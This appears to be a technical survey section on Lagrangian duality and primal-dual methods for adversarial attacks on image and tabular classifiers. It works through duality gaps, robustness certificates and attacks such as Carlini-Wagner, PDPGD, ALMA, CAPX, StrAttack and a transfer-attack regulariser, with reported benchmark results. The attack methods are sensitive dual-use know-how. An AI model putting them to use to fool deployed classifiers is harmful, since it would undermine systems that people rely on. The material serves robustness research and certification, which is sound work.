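This is weak duality. For any loss, every choice of nonnegative multipliers gives an upper bound on the worst loss. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. It is convex for any $F$, because $q$ is a maximum of functions that are affine in $\lambda$. The duality gap is the lowest bound minus the worst loss, and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

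With a linear loss $\langle g,\delta\rangle$, a budget $B$ priced at $\lambda$ and a cap $c$ priced at $\mu$, the Lagrangian is

$$\langle g,\delta\rangle - \lambda\|\delta\|_1 - \mu\|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda B + \mu c.$$

Doubling $\delta$ doubles the first three terms, so the dual function is infinite if their sum is ever positive. The sum is never positive exactly when $g$ splits into a part whose entries have magnitude at most $\lambda$ and a part whose entries' magnitudes sum to at most $\mu$. The dual function then equals $\lambda B + \mu c$. For the earlier example with $g = (4,3,2,1)$, $B = 2$ and $c = 0.8$, the optimal multipliers are $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 3$.

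If the gap is zero, the inequalities above all become equalities at the worst perturbation and the optimal multipliers. Every product $\lambda_j(\varepsilon_j - \|\delta\|_{(j)})$ must then be zero, which is called complementary slackness. A multiplier $\lambda_j$ can therefore be positive only if the perturbation lies on the boundary of the corresponding norm ball, where $\|\delta\|_{(j)} = \varepsilon_j$.

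The multipliers also measure how much the gain grows when a radius increases slightly. Raising the budget in the example from 2 to 2.1 lets the third coordinate move by 0.5 instead of 0.4, which adds $0.1\lambda = 0.2$ to the gain. Raising the cap from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the best perturbation to $(0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0)$ and adds $0.1\mu = 0.3$. For larger changes, the multiplier gives only a bound. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that loosening limit $j$ by $u$ adds at most $\lambda_j u$, while tightening it by $u$ removes at least that much. Raising the budget from 2 to 3, for instance, adds 1.4 to the gain rather than the bound of 2, because the third coordinate reaches its cap and the rest of the budget goes to the fourth, which has a smaller gradient.

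### When the dual is exact

Strong duality holds if the loss is concave, the constraints are convex, and some perturbation satisfies every constraint strictly. Linear constraints, such as the box, don't have to be satisfied strictly. Joint norm constraints always meet the last two conditions, since balls are convex and $\delta = 0$ is strictly inside all of them, so only the concavity condition can fail.

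A neural network's loss violates the concavity condition for strong duality, even over small distances. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the scores are linear in $\delta$. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss is convex in $\delta$ there, whereas strong duality requires it to be concave.

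### A gap worked by hand

Quadratic functions are the simplest losses that are not concave, and three coordinates are enough to produce a gap. Take

$$F(a,b,c) = -2(ab + bc + ca), \qquad |a|,\ |b|,\ |c| \le 1,$$

where $c$ is for the moment a coordinate and the cap is 1. $F$ contains no squares, so it is linear in each coordinate separately, and some corner of the cube attains its maximum. If all three signs agree, $F = -6$. If one differs, as in $(1,1,-1)$, then $F = 2$. The worst allowed loss is therefore 2.

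For the dual, write the limits as $a^2 \le 1$, $b^2 \le 1$ and $c^2 \le 1$. With all three prices equal to 1, the Lagrangian is

$$-2(ab+bc+ca) + (1-a^2) + (1-b^2) + (1-c^2) = 3 - (a+b+c)^2,$$

which is never more than 3. No other prices do better. The dual function is finite only if the quadratic part of the Lagrangian is never positive. At $(1,-1,0)$ that part equals $2 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, so $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ must be at least 2, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Adding the three conditions gives $\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3 \ge 3$, and this sum is the dual value. The gap is 1.

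Suppose we replace the three limits with the single limit $a^2+b^2+c^2 \le 3$, a ball that touches the corners of the cube. Because $F = a^2+b^2+c^2-(a+b+c)^2$, the loss can't exceed 3, and it reaches 3 at about $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$. A multiplier of 1 on this limit also gives an upper bound of 3, so there is no longer a duality gap.

The way one writes the limits matters too. Boyd and Vandenberghe warn that equivalent forms of a problem can have very different duals, and here they range from useless to trivial:

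| How the Lagrangian handles the cube | Dual value |
|---|---|
| prices on $\lvert a\rvert$, $\lvert b\rvert$, $\lvert c\rvert$ | infinite |
| prices on $a^2$, $b^2$, $c^2$ | 3 |
| no prices, with the maximum taken over the cube itself | 2 |

In the top row, $F$ grows quadratically with the perturbation while the penalty grows only linearly, so $F$ eventually outgrows the penalty however large the multiplier is. The bottom row is exact only because it is the same as the original problem.

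In general, the dual value is the best average loss available to an attacker who may randomise and has to respect the limits only on average. Here that value is 3. For example, the attacker can pick one of $(1.22,-1.22,0)$, $(1.22,0,-1.22)$ and $(0,1.22,-1.22)$ at random. Each gives a loss of 3 and breaks two of the three limits, but the average of each squared coordinate is 1, so the limits hold on average.

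Joint limits don't always create a duality gap. When the cap of 1 is combined with an l2 limit, $a^2+b^2+c^2 \le R$, the worst loss and the dual value are both 2 at $R = 2$. As $R$ rises from 2 to 3, the dual value rises with it, but the worst loss stays at 2. At $R = 2.5$, the optimal multiplier on the l2 limit is 1, even though loosening that limit slightly doesn't increase the worst loss. When there is a gap, a multiplier measures how fast the dual value rises as the limit is loosened, which may differ from how fast the worst loss rises.

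### One quadratic limit and several

A quadratic loss with one quadratic constraint never has a duality gap, provided that some point satisfies the constraint strictly. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, trace this result to Yakubovich, who proved it in 1971. His proof starts with a loss $F$ and a constraint function $G$ that contain only squares and products of coordinates, and plots every perturbation as the point $(F(\delta), G(\delta))$ in a plane. Dines had shown that these points form a convex set, even when neither function is convex. None of them lies in the region where the constraint holds and the loss is better than the best allowed value. A straight line therefore separates the set from that region, and its slope gives the multiplier. Adding a coordinate extends the proof to functions with linear terms.

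Each additional limit adds a dimension to the plot, and the set of points may no longer be convex. In the example, averaging the three random choices gives a loss of 3 and squared coordinates $(1,1,1)$, but no single perturbation gives both.

A single l2 limit also makes the problem easy to solve. *Approximation Algorithms for Quadratic Programming* (Fu, Luo and Ye, 1998) proves that for one ellipsoid an algorithm can get within any error $\epsilon$ of the optimum in a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables and $\log(1/\epsilon)$. A single ball of another norm can be harder. *Global Quadratic Optimization via Conic Relaxation* (Nesterov, 1998) gives a method with a guaranteed relative accuracy of $1 - 2/p$ for lp balls with $p \ge 2$, so the method is exact for l2 and its guarantee weakens as $p$ grows. The l-infinity ball consists of $d$ separate limits, one per coordinate,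 which is why a cap alone produced the duality gap above.

Some problems with several limits still have no gap. *Convexity Properties Associated with Nonconvex Quadratic Matrix Functions* (Beck, 2009) proves this for a class of problems with similar quadratic terms. *An Improved Analysis of Semidefinite Approximation Bound for Nonconvex Nonhomogeneous Quadratic Optimization* (Hsia, Wang and Xu, 2014) quotes a bound by Ye and Zhang for $m \ge 2$ ellipsoids centred at zero and a loss with no linear term. Under this bound, the worst loss is at least the dual value divided by $m-1$ or the number of coordinates, whichever is smaller. With two such limits the divisor is 1, so there is no gap. For the three limits of the cube, the bound guarantees a worst loss of at least 1.5, and the true value is 2.

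### How large the gap can be

With thousands of limits, a logarithmic bound is much better. Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky (1999), in *On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center*, proved that for any quadratic form and $m$ ellipsoids centred at zero,

$$\text{worst loss} \ \ge\ \frac{\text{dual value}}{2\ln(2m^2)},$$

and that one can efficiently find a perturbation that achieves this much. Their method is a semidefinite relaxation, which here has the same value as the Lagrangian dual. It replaces each coordinate with a vector and each product of coordinates with an inner product. In the example, three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero and give 3, whereas three numbers equal to 1 or $-1$ can't add up to zero.

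The second-order approximation of a network's loss also has a linear term, which comes from the gradient. The logarithmic bound still applies if every limit is centred at zero, because multiplying the linear term by an extra coordinate $t$, with $t^2 \le 1$, turns it into a quadratic term. For CIFAR-10 with an l2 radius and a cap on each coordinate, there are 3,074 limits, including the one on $t$, and the largest increase in the approximate loss is at least about 1/34 of the dual value.

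The box is not centred at zero, and this can destroy the guarantee. For off-centre limits, Hsia and colleagues prove that the worst loss is at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{(\sqrt{r}+\gamma)^2}$$

times the dual value, where $r$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2m}$ and $\gamma$ measures how far off-centre the most lopsided limit is. For a pixel of value $x_i$ limited only by the box, the offset is $|2x_i - 1|$. A single black or white pixel makes $\gamma$ equal to 1, and the guaranteed fraction is then zero.

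No efficient algorithm is likely to solve these problems exactly. He, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds for Indefinite Homogeneous Quadratic Optimization*, note that maximising a quadratic form under several quadratic constraints is NP-hard even when the form and all the constraints are convex. That case is relevant to attacks because a ReLU network's cross-entropy loss is locally convex. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, study robust optimisation, where a designer chooses the decision that does best against the worst data in a given set. This problem is also typically NP-hard when the set is a box or an intersection of ellipsoids, so they approximate it with a single semidefinite program.

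Even a good approximation can be hard to compute. In *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs*, Arora, Berger and colleagues (2005) studied the problem of maximising a quadratic form without squares over vectors of $1$s and $-1$s, which, as in the small example, is equivalent to maximising over the whole cube. Earlier work had shown that approximating the maximum within any factor better than 13/11 is NP-hard. Arora and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a certain power of $\log n$, unless every problem in NP can be solved in time $n^{\log^3 n}$. The worst-case ratio between the relaxation and the true value grows in proportion to $\log n$, so the logarithmic bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

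These are worst cases. He and colleagues mention simulations of a related minimisation problem in which the ratio was typically close to 1.

### Fixed penalty weights can miss the solution

A penalty attack fixes the multipliers and maximises the Lagrangian. If there is a duality gap, this may never produce a solution of the constrained problem, whichever multipliers are chosen. Adding $a^2+b^2+c^2$ to the loss in the example leaves the six corners with mixed signs as the only solutions, with a loss of 5, and raises the dual value to 6. At each of these corners every squared coordinate equals 1, so the penalty terms are zero and the Lagrangian is 5 for all multipliers. But the maximum of the Lagrangian is always at least 6, so none of these corners ever maximises it.

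With one constraint, a plot shows why multipliers can miss the solution. Boyd and Vandenberghe plot the constraint value of every point against its objective value. For an attack, choosing a multiplier amounts to lowering a line of that slope until it touches the plotted points. The line can touch only the outer edge of the set, so it misses any solution that lies in a dent. Suppose an attacker changes a single pixel by $\delta$, between $-1$ and 1, and the loss is $\delta^2$, with the limit $|\delta| \le 0.5$. If the multiplier on $|\delta|$ is below 1, the attacker changes the pixel by the full 1. If it is above 1, the attacker leaves the pixel alone, and at exactly 1 these two options tie. No multiplier leads to a change of 0.5, which is the best attack within the limit.

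Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, faced a similar choice with constraints on classifiers instead of norms. They wanted to fool some face classifiers without affecting others, because a plain attack on a gender classifier had also lowered the accuracy of a glasses classifier from 98.69% to 88.42%. For linear classifiers and the l2 norm, they derived a dual with one multiplier per classifier. For deep networks, they used preset weights for simplicity, which removes any guarantee that every constraint holds.

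### From a dual bound to a certificate

Weak duality holds despite the gap, so a dual value can prove that a model is robust. If an error requires the quadratic loss to rise by 3.5, the bound of 3 in the original example rules it out. If an error requires a rise of only 2.5, the bound is inconclusive, even though the true maximum of 2 is too small to cause one.

For a neural network, the bound is hard to compute because the dual function is the maximum of a non-concave function. Gradient ascent may stop short of that maximum and return a value too low to count as an upper bound. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, avoid this by also treating the equations that connect the layers as constraints, each with its own vector of multipliers. They compute these multipliers by a formula, working backwards from the scores to the input. The problem then separates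 into one small maximisation per layer, each with a simple upper bound.

Let $M$ be the score of the correct class minus that of a particular wrong class, and let $\nu$ be the multiplier vector that reaches the input. For an allowed set $S$, the certificate is

$$\min_{\delta\in S} M(x+\delta)\ \ge\ -\langle \nu, x\rangle - \sigma_S(\nu) - H,$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the support function of $S$ and $H$ collects the terms from the layers. If the right-hand side is positive for every wrong class, no perturbation in $S$ can change the prediction. Wong and colleagues state the theorem for one ball, but their proof allows any input set whose support function one can bound. For joint limits, $\sigma_S(\nu)$ comes from the same formula as in the linear case.

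Most of the looseness comes from the ReLU units. If a unit's input can range from $\ell < 0$ to $u > 0$, the method bounds its output from above by the straight line from $(\ell, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, and from below by a parallel line through the origin. It represents units whose input can't change sign exactly as they are. The bounds $\ell$ and $u$ come from applying the same certificate to the earlier layers, so intersecting the norm balls changes the calculation at every layer as well as in the final formula.

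A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the effect. Let the correct class lead by

$$3.8 - \max(2\delta_1+\delta_2,\,0) - \max(-2\delta_1+\delta_2,\,0),$$

with an l1 budget of 1.5 and a cap of 1. Under both limits, the input of each unit lies between $-2.5$ and 2.5. The two upper lines are $(2\delta_1+\delta_2+2.5)/2$ and $(-2\delta_1+\delta_2+2.5)/2$, which add up to $\delta_2 + 2.5$. Since $\delta_2$ can't exceed 1, the units subtract at most 3.5, and the correct class keeps a lead of at least 0.3.

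| Allowed set | Range of each unit's input | Certified lead | True smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 budget of 1.5 | $-3$ to 3 | $-0.7$ | 0.8 |
| cap of 1 | $-3$ to 3 | $-0.2$ | 0.8 |
| both | $-2.5$ to 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The network is robust in all three cases, but the method proves it only for the intersection. That proof needs the narrower ranges, because applying both limits only in the last step, with the ranges from the cap alone, would give $-0.2$ again.

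Joint limits rule out one computational shortcut. An exact certificate requires every entry of $\nu$, and the computation grows with the square of the network's size. To train against l-infinity perturbations, Wong and colleagues instead estimate the l1 norm of $\nu$ by multiplying it by a random matrix with Cauchy-distributed entries and taking the median magnitude of the results. The support function for a budget and a cap depends on the largest entries of $\nu$, which this method doesn't compute. The smaller of the two single-ball bounds, $B\|\nu\|_\infty$ and $c\|\nu\|_1$, is always valid and takes less computation, but it is looser.

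Wong and colleagues tested only single norm balls. In 2018 their best CIFAR-10 system had a certified error of 36.4% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, down from the previous best of 80%. This means that no allowed attack could make it misclassify more than 36.4% of test images. The system was a cascade of networks, each handling the images that the previous ones could not certify. At 8/255, the certified error was 71%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 53% under the strongest known attacks. Nearly all of the 71% was error on clean images, so the main drawback of certification at this radius was lost accuracy.

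Later verifiers tightened these linear bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lines for each image and by splitting uncertain units into on and off cases. Each split can double the number of cases, so large networks still take a lot of computation to certify. These methods would handle joint limits in the same way, by using the largest value of a linear function over the allowed set.

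## Primal-dual, augmented Lagrangian and splitting attacks

Some attacks start with rough multipliers and correct them while they change the perturbation. This helps when a condition has no simple projection. The most important such condition is that the model must make an error, since the set of perturbations that fool a neural network is too complicated to project onto. Most of these attacks therefore solve the minimum-norm problem, using the multiplier to weight the penalty for failing to cause an error.

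### Searching for one penalty weight

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published the attack that most later ones compare themselves with. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\,h(x+\delta),$$

where $h$ is the same shortfall in the wrong class's score as in the elastic-net attack, which later added an l1 term to this objective. If $\lambda$ is too low, the model still classifies the image correctly, and if it is too high, the perturbation is larger than necessary. A binary search looks for the value in between, and Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, point out that the optimisation has to restart for every value it tries.

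The restarts take a lot of computation. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, ran the attack with nine values of $\lambda$ and up to 10,000 iterations for each. On CIFAR-10 this took about 78,000 forward passes and as many backward passes per image. Reusing one image's $\lambda$ for the next doesn't work well, because the best value varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models.

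Each extra norm limit with its own penalty weight multiplies the number of runs in a grid search. Trying nine values per weight takes 81 runs for two weights and 729 for three. Separate binary searches would not avoid this, because the weights interact. In the elastic-net attack, for instance, a higher weight on the l1 norm raised the l-infinity norm. It is also unclear from a failed run which weight was wrong. Even a complete grid can miss the best attack because of the duality gap.

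### PDPGD

Matyasko and Chau treat the search as a game between two players who move at the same time. One player chooses the perturbation, and the other chooses two weights, $\lambda_1$ on the norm and $\lambda_2$ on the error requirement, which add up to 1. The first player minimises

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \log\big(1+e^{M(x+\delta)}\big),$$

where $M$ is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The second player ignores the logarithm and looks only at whether the model is actually wrong. This matters because the logarithm never reaches zero, so a player who used it would keep raising $\lambda_2$ after the attack had succeeded. Since the players have different objectives, each has its own "proxy-Lagrangian", and the game has only a weaker kind of equilibrium than an ordinary Lagrangian game.

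With $\lambda = \lambda_1/\lambda_2$ and step length $t$, each iteration of the proximal version does the following:

1. Take a gradient step on the logarithmic loss alone, from $\delta$ to $a$.
2. Replace $a$ with the $z$ that minimises $\lambda\|z\| + \frac{1}{2t}\|z-a\|_2^2$.
3. Clip the result to the box.
4. Raise $\lambda_2$ if the model was still right at the old $\delta$, and lower it if the model was wrong.

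The second operation, called a proximal step, avoids the slow progress of ordinary gradient steps on norms with corners. Its effect depends on the norm. Take $a = (0.6, -0.3, 0.2, 0)$ and a price of $t\lambda = 0.2$:

| Norm | Result of the proximal step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | $(0.4, -0.1, 0, 0)$ | moves every entry towards zero by 0.2 |
| l2 | $(0.43, -0.21, 0.14, 0)$ | shortens the whole vector by 0.2 |
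| l-infinity | $(0.4, -0.3, 0.2, 0)$ | cuts only the largest entry |

The attack always keeps the perturbation inside the box, but the perturbation does not fool the model at every step. The attack therefore records the smallest perturbation that has fooled the model so far.

Matyasko and Chau minimised one norm at a time, but it is easy to add a cap on the change to each coordinate to the l1 version. The attack would clip each coordinate to the interval allowed by both the cap and the box. Soft thresholding followed by clipping is exact for a fixed penalty weight, so the combined step needs no search. A single run would then estimate the smallest l1 budget that breaks the model under that cap. An l2 radius could be added with a one-dimensional search for a scaling factor, as in the joint projection. These extensions follow from the mathematics, but the 2021 experiments didn't test them.

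Those experiments used 1,000 images from each of three datasets, with three models per dataset and five radii per model. The table gives the average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where lower means a stronger attack. PDPGD ran from 100 random starts.

| Norm | PDPGD | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 30.8% | 31.6% (Fast Adaptive Boundary) |
| l2 | 35.9% | 36.6% (Fast Adaptive Boundary) |
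| l1 | 18.4% | 20.8% (elastic net) |
| l0 | 25.0% | 30.5% (CornerSearch) |

PDPGD had the lowest average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and norm. The exception was l-infinity on a subset of ImageNet, where PGD was ahead by 0.15 points. With only ten starts, the l2 version was stronger than Carlini and Wagner's attack and took 1,157 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15,230. The l1 comparison is less conclusive, because it used the older kind of PGD as a baseline and did not include l1-APGD.

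### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier responds to a violation only after it has happened, so it tends to overshoot. The simplest example has one coordinate $\delta$, one multiplier $v$ and the Lagrangian $v\delta$, whose solution is $\delta = v = 0$. Gradient descent updates the perturbation, $\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \alpha v_t$, and gradient ascent updates the multiplier. If the multiplier update uses the old perturbation, $v_{t+1} = v_t + \beta\delta_t$, the pair spirals outwards, and its distance from the solution (in suitably scaled units) grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha\beta}$ per step. If it uses the new perturbation, $v_{t+1} = v_t + \beta\delta_{t+1}$, the pair circles the solution forever when the steps are small.

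A loss that isn't concave adds a worse problem, because there may be no value at which the multiplier can settle. In the earlier single-pixel example, with a loss of $\delta^2$ and a limit of $|\delta| \le 0.5$, the attacker's best perturbation drops from 1 to 0 as the multiplier rises past 1. A multiplier that rises after violations and falls otherwise will keep crossing 1, so the perturbation will keep jumping between 1 and 0.

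Smaller or smoothed updates slow the oscillation but don't remove its cause. Matyasko and Chau use both, with a moving average of the multiplier and a learning rate that falls to a tenth of its initial value. Oscillation does limited harm in a minimum-norm attack, because the attack keeps its best result and every crossing of the decision boundary produces another candidate. It would matter more with several norm limits, because a candidate would have to satisfy all of them in the same iteration.

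The augmented Lagrangian removes the cause in the pixel example by adding a quadratic penalty to the price. Let $e = |\delta| - 0.5$ be the excess over the limit. The attacker now maximises

$$\delta^2 - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max(0,\ \mu+\rho e)^2 - \mu^2\Big],$$

and then updates the multiplier to $\max(0, \mu + \rho e)$. With $\rho = 10$ and a starting multiplier of zero, an attacker who brightens the pixel gets:

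| Round | Multiplier $\mu$ | Best $\delta$ | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.508 | 1.016 |
| 4 | 1.016 | 0.498 | 0.996 |

The perturbation approaches 0.5, which a linear penalty with a fixed weight could not produce. Convergence requires $\rho > 2$, so that the quadratic penalty curves more steeply than the loss. The multiplier is also needed, because the quadratic penalty alone would leave $\delta$ at 0.625.

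### ALMA

Rony and colleagues adapted this method to minimum-norm attacks as ALMA, which updates the multiplier at every iteration. A standard augmented Lagrangian method nearly solves a full optimization problem before each multiplier update, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred iterations.

Let $m$ measure how far the model is from making an error. It is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change it. The penalty on $m$ is

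$$P(m) = \begin{cases} \mu m + \mu\rho m^2 + \tfrac16\rho^2m^3 & \text{if } m \ge 0,\\[2pt] \mu m/(1-\rho m) & \text{if } m<0. \end{cases}$$

Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute $m$ and the slope $P'(m)$.
2. Replace $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)P'(m)$, within fixed bounds.
3. Take a gradient step on the perturbation's size plus $P(m)$, and clip to the box.
4. Every ten iterations, multiply $\rho$ by 1.2 if no attack has succeeded yet and $m$ has not fallen by at least 5%.

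With $\mu = \rho = 1$, the slope is 2.125 at $m = 0.5$, where the model is still right, and 0.44 at $m = -0.5$, where it is wrong. Using the slope as the next multiplier makes the multiplier spike. The moving average with $\alpha = 0.9$ changes it only from 1 to 1.11 or 0.94. On one handwritten digit, the final perturbation had an l2 norm of 2.13 without the moving average and 1.71 with it. The step length also stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value, which reduces later swings.

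The main experiments covered three datasets and ten models. These are the l2 results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over three models. All four attacks succeeded on every image.

| Attack | Median l2 norm | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.40 | 78,081 |
| APGD with a search over radii | 0.38 | 5,345 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 0.40 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.38 | 1,000 |

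ALMA did less well for l1 on ImageNet, where its median norm was 12.1. The fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues reached 7.6, though it failed on about 6% of the images. ALMA's main advantage is that it works with any differentiable measure of perturbation size, and Rony and colleagues also ran it with two perceptual distances.

ALMA enforces only the box constraint at every step, and the published version minimises one distance. A per-coordinate cap would fit into the existing clipping step. A second norm limit could have its own $\mu$ and $\rho$, with the excess over the radius in place of $m$. This is again an inference, and the multipliers could interfere with each other in ways that a single moving average doesn't control.

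### CAPX and many constraints

Data about loans or network traffic must satisfy many relationships between features, and an attack that breaks them is easy to detect. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives each relationship its own multiplier. Its method, CAPX, minimizes the l2 norm of a universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that works for many inputs. A variant attacks one input at a time.

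Write each constraint as $g_j(x+\delta) \le b_j$, and treat the requirement of an error as one more constraint. The method first turns each inequality into an equality by adding a non-negative slack variable. The best slack has a formula, and substituting it leaves

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_j\Big[\lambda_j\zeta_j + \tfrac{\rho_j}{2}\zeta_j^2\Big], \qquad \zeta_j = \max\Big(g_j(x+\delta)-b_j,\ -\frac{\lambda_j}{\rho_j}\Big).$$

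The attack alternates between lowering this function in $\delta$ and raising it in the multipliers. With the maximum's second argument held fixed, the slope in $\lambda_j$ is $\zeta_j$, so a step of length $\rho_j$ changes the multiplier to $\max(0, \lambda_j + \rho_j(g_j - b_j))$, as in the pixel example. For a universal perturbation, each constraint has a separate multiplier for each input. A thousand inputs with twenty relationships each would need 21,000 multipliers, including those for the errors, which is too many for any search over fixed weights.

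Nishad and colleagues tested CAPX on data about loans, network traffic, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems. An attack counted as successful only if the altered input satisfied every constraint and the classifier misclassified it. CAPX's success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method, and its run time was at least 45 times shorter. Much of the speed probably comes from processing inputs in parallel on graphics processors, since one of the main earlier methods for non-linear constraints relies on a slow genetic algorithm.

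The tests minimised an l2 norm under feature constraints and didn't combine several norm balls. Norm limits could be added as further constraints, although the l1 norm would need a smooth approximation because the method assumes differentiable functions. The separate penalty weights $\rho_j$ would be useful because the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 in l1 and 8/255 per coordinate differ by a factor of nearly 400. The perturbation may violate any of the constraints until the run has converged, so one would still have to check or project the final result.

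### ADMM and separate copies of the perturbation

ADMM, which appeared earlier as a way to compute projections, can also solve the whole attack problem. It gives each part of the problem its own copy of the perturbation and uses multipliers to push the copies to be equal. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses two copies, one for the norm and one for the classifier's loss, so switching between l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity mainly changes the update for the norm copy. The framework minimises one norm at a time, and its l2 attack still needs a binary search for the weight on the loss.

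Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, extended the method to several conditions at once. Their attack, StrAttack, divides the image into small squares of pixels and minimises

$$f(x+\delta) + \gamma\|\delta\|_2^2 + \tau\sum_G\|\delta_G\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c,\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $f$ is Carlini and Wagner's loss and $\delta_G$ is the part of the perturbation in square $G$. The sum encourages whole squares to stay unchanged. One copy, $z$, handles the loss, and three others handle the remaining terms. Each copy $\delta_k$ starts from $a_k = z - r_k$, where $r_k$ is its multiplier divided by a constant $\rho$:

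| Copy | Term | Update of $a_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1$ | squared l2 norm | multiply by $\rho/(\rho+2\gamma)$ |
| $\delta_2$ | cap and box | clip each coordinate |
| $\delta_3$ | sum over squares | shorten each square's vector by $\tau/\rho$, stopping at zero |

The main copy then moves towards the others and down the gradient of the loss, and the multipliers record the remaining disagreement:

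$$z \leftarrow \frac{\eta z + \rho\sum_k(\delta_k + r_k) - \nabla f(x+z)}{\eta + 3\rho}, \qquad r_k \leftarrow r_k + \delta_k - z.$$

The sum in the first formula uses the new copies and the old multipliers, and a growing $\eta$ makes the steps shorter over time. If the squares overlap, each needs its own copy, so memory use grows quickly. For example, sliding a 2×2-pixel square across a CIFAR-10 image one pixel at a time creates 961 squares.

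StrAttack combines a hard cap with other measures of size, but the l2 and group terms have fixed weights rather than limits. To add an l1 budget, one could introduce a fourth copy and project it onto the l1 ball, changing $3\rho$ to $4\rho$. Each further ball would need one more copy and the ordinary projection onto that ball. Only $\delta_2$ satisfies the cap and the box at every step, and it may violate a limit that another copy handles, so an attack that stops early would need a final joint projection.

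Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, aiming each at all nine wrong classes. Every attack in the table succeeded in all average-case trials:

| Attack | Coordinates changed | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| StrAttack, separate squares | 487 | 7.13 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| StrAttack, overlapping squares | 562 | 7.05 | 0.328 | 0.047 |

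StrAttack changed about a sixth as many coordinates with nearly the same l2 norm, but its largest change was bigger. This is expected when a perturbation with a similar l2 norm occupies fewer coordinates. Xu and colleagues write that StrAttack also had the lowest l-infinity norms on CIFAR-10, but their own figures contradict this.

A second experiment tested the cap more directly, on the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist l-infinity attacks. It used a refined version of the attack that first finds which coordinates to change and then optimises only those. At caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this version fooled the network on 1%, 2%, 10% and 99% of images, changing 279 coordinates on average. Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack fooled it on 1%, 2%, 10% and 96%, but changed 723 coordinates on average. Limiting the changes to about a third of the image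 therefore didn't make the capped attack weaker on this network.

### A penalty inside a cap

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, applied a primal-dual method to transfer attacks. The attacker in this setting computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also fools others. Strong transfer attacks push many coordinates all the way to the cap, which leaves visible speckles. The new method, called ST, therefore adds a price on the largest change:

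$$\max_\delta\ F(\delta) - \lambda\|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

Because l1 and l-infinity are dual norms, the penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty$ equals the largest value of $\langle v,\delta\rangle$ over all $v$ with $\|v\|_1 \le \lambda$. This $v$ becomes a second variable with one entry per coordinate. If $a_t$ is the direction that the original attack would take, the updates are

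$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(\delta_t + \alpha a_t - \alpha v_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = \Pi_\lambda\big(v_t + \beta(2\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)\big),$$

where the clip enforces the cap and the box, and $\Pi_\lambda$ projects onto the l1 ball of radius $\lambda$. The scheme is known as Condat-Vũ splitting, after Laurent Condat and Bằng Công Vũ. The perturbation satisfies the hard limits at every step. An optional relaxation, which moves beyond the new point instead of stopping there, can break them, but the default setting does not use it.

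The term $2\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t$ counters oscillation. It is the point the perturbation would reach next if it repeated its last move. In the example with the Lagrangian $v\delta$, using this term shrinks the distance from the solution by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\alpha\beta}$ per step in the long run, if $\alpha\beta$ is between 0 and 1, instead of letting the pair circle. Dai and colleagues set $\alpha\beta$ to about 1.004, slightly outside the condition of their convergence theorem, which in any case assumes a concave loss.

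The tests added ST to seven existing attacks and used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a cap of 16/255 and ten iterations. The success rate, averaged over the surrogate and seven unseen models, rose for six of the attacks and fell by 0.44 points for the seventh. LPIPS, which compares images through a neural network's internal features, improved by 17% on average. NIQE, which scores how unnatural an image looks on its own, improved by 14%. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the gains in LPIPS and NIQE, averaged over three attacks, were only 7% and 9%.

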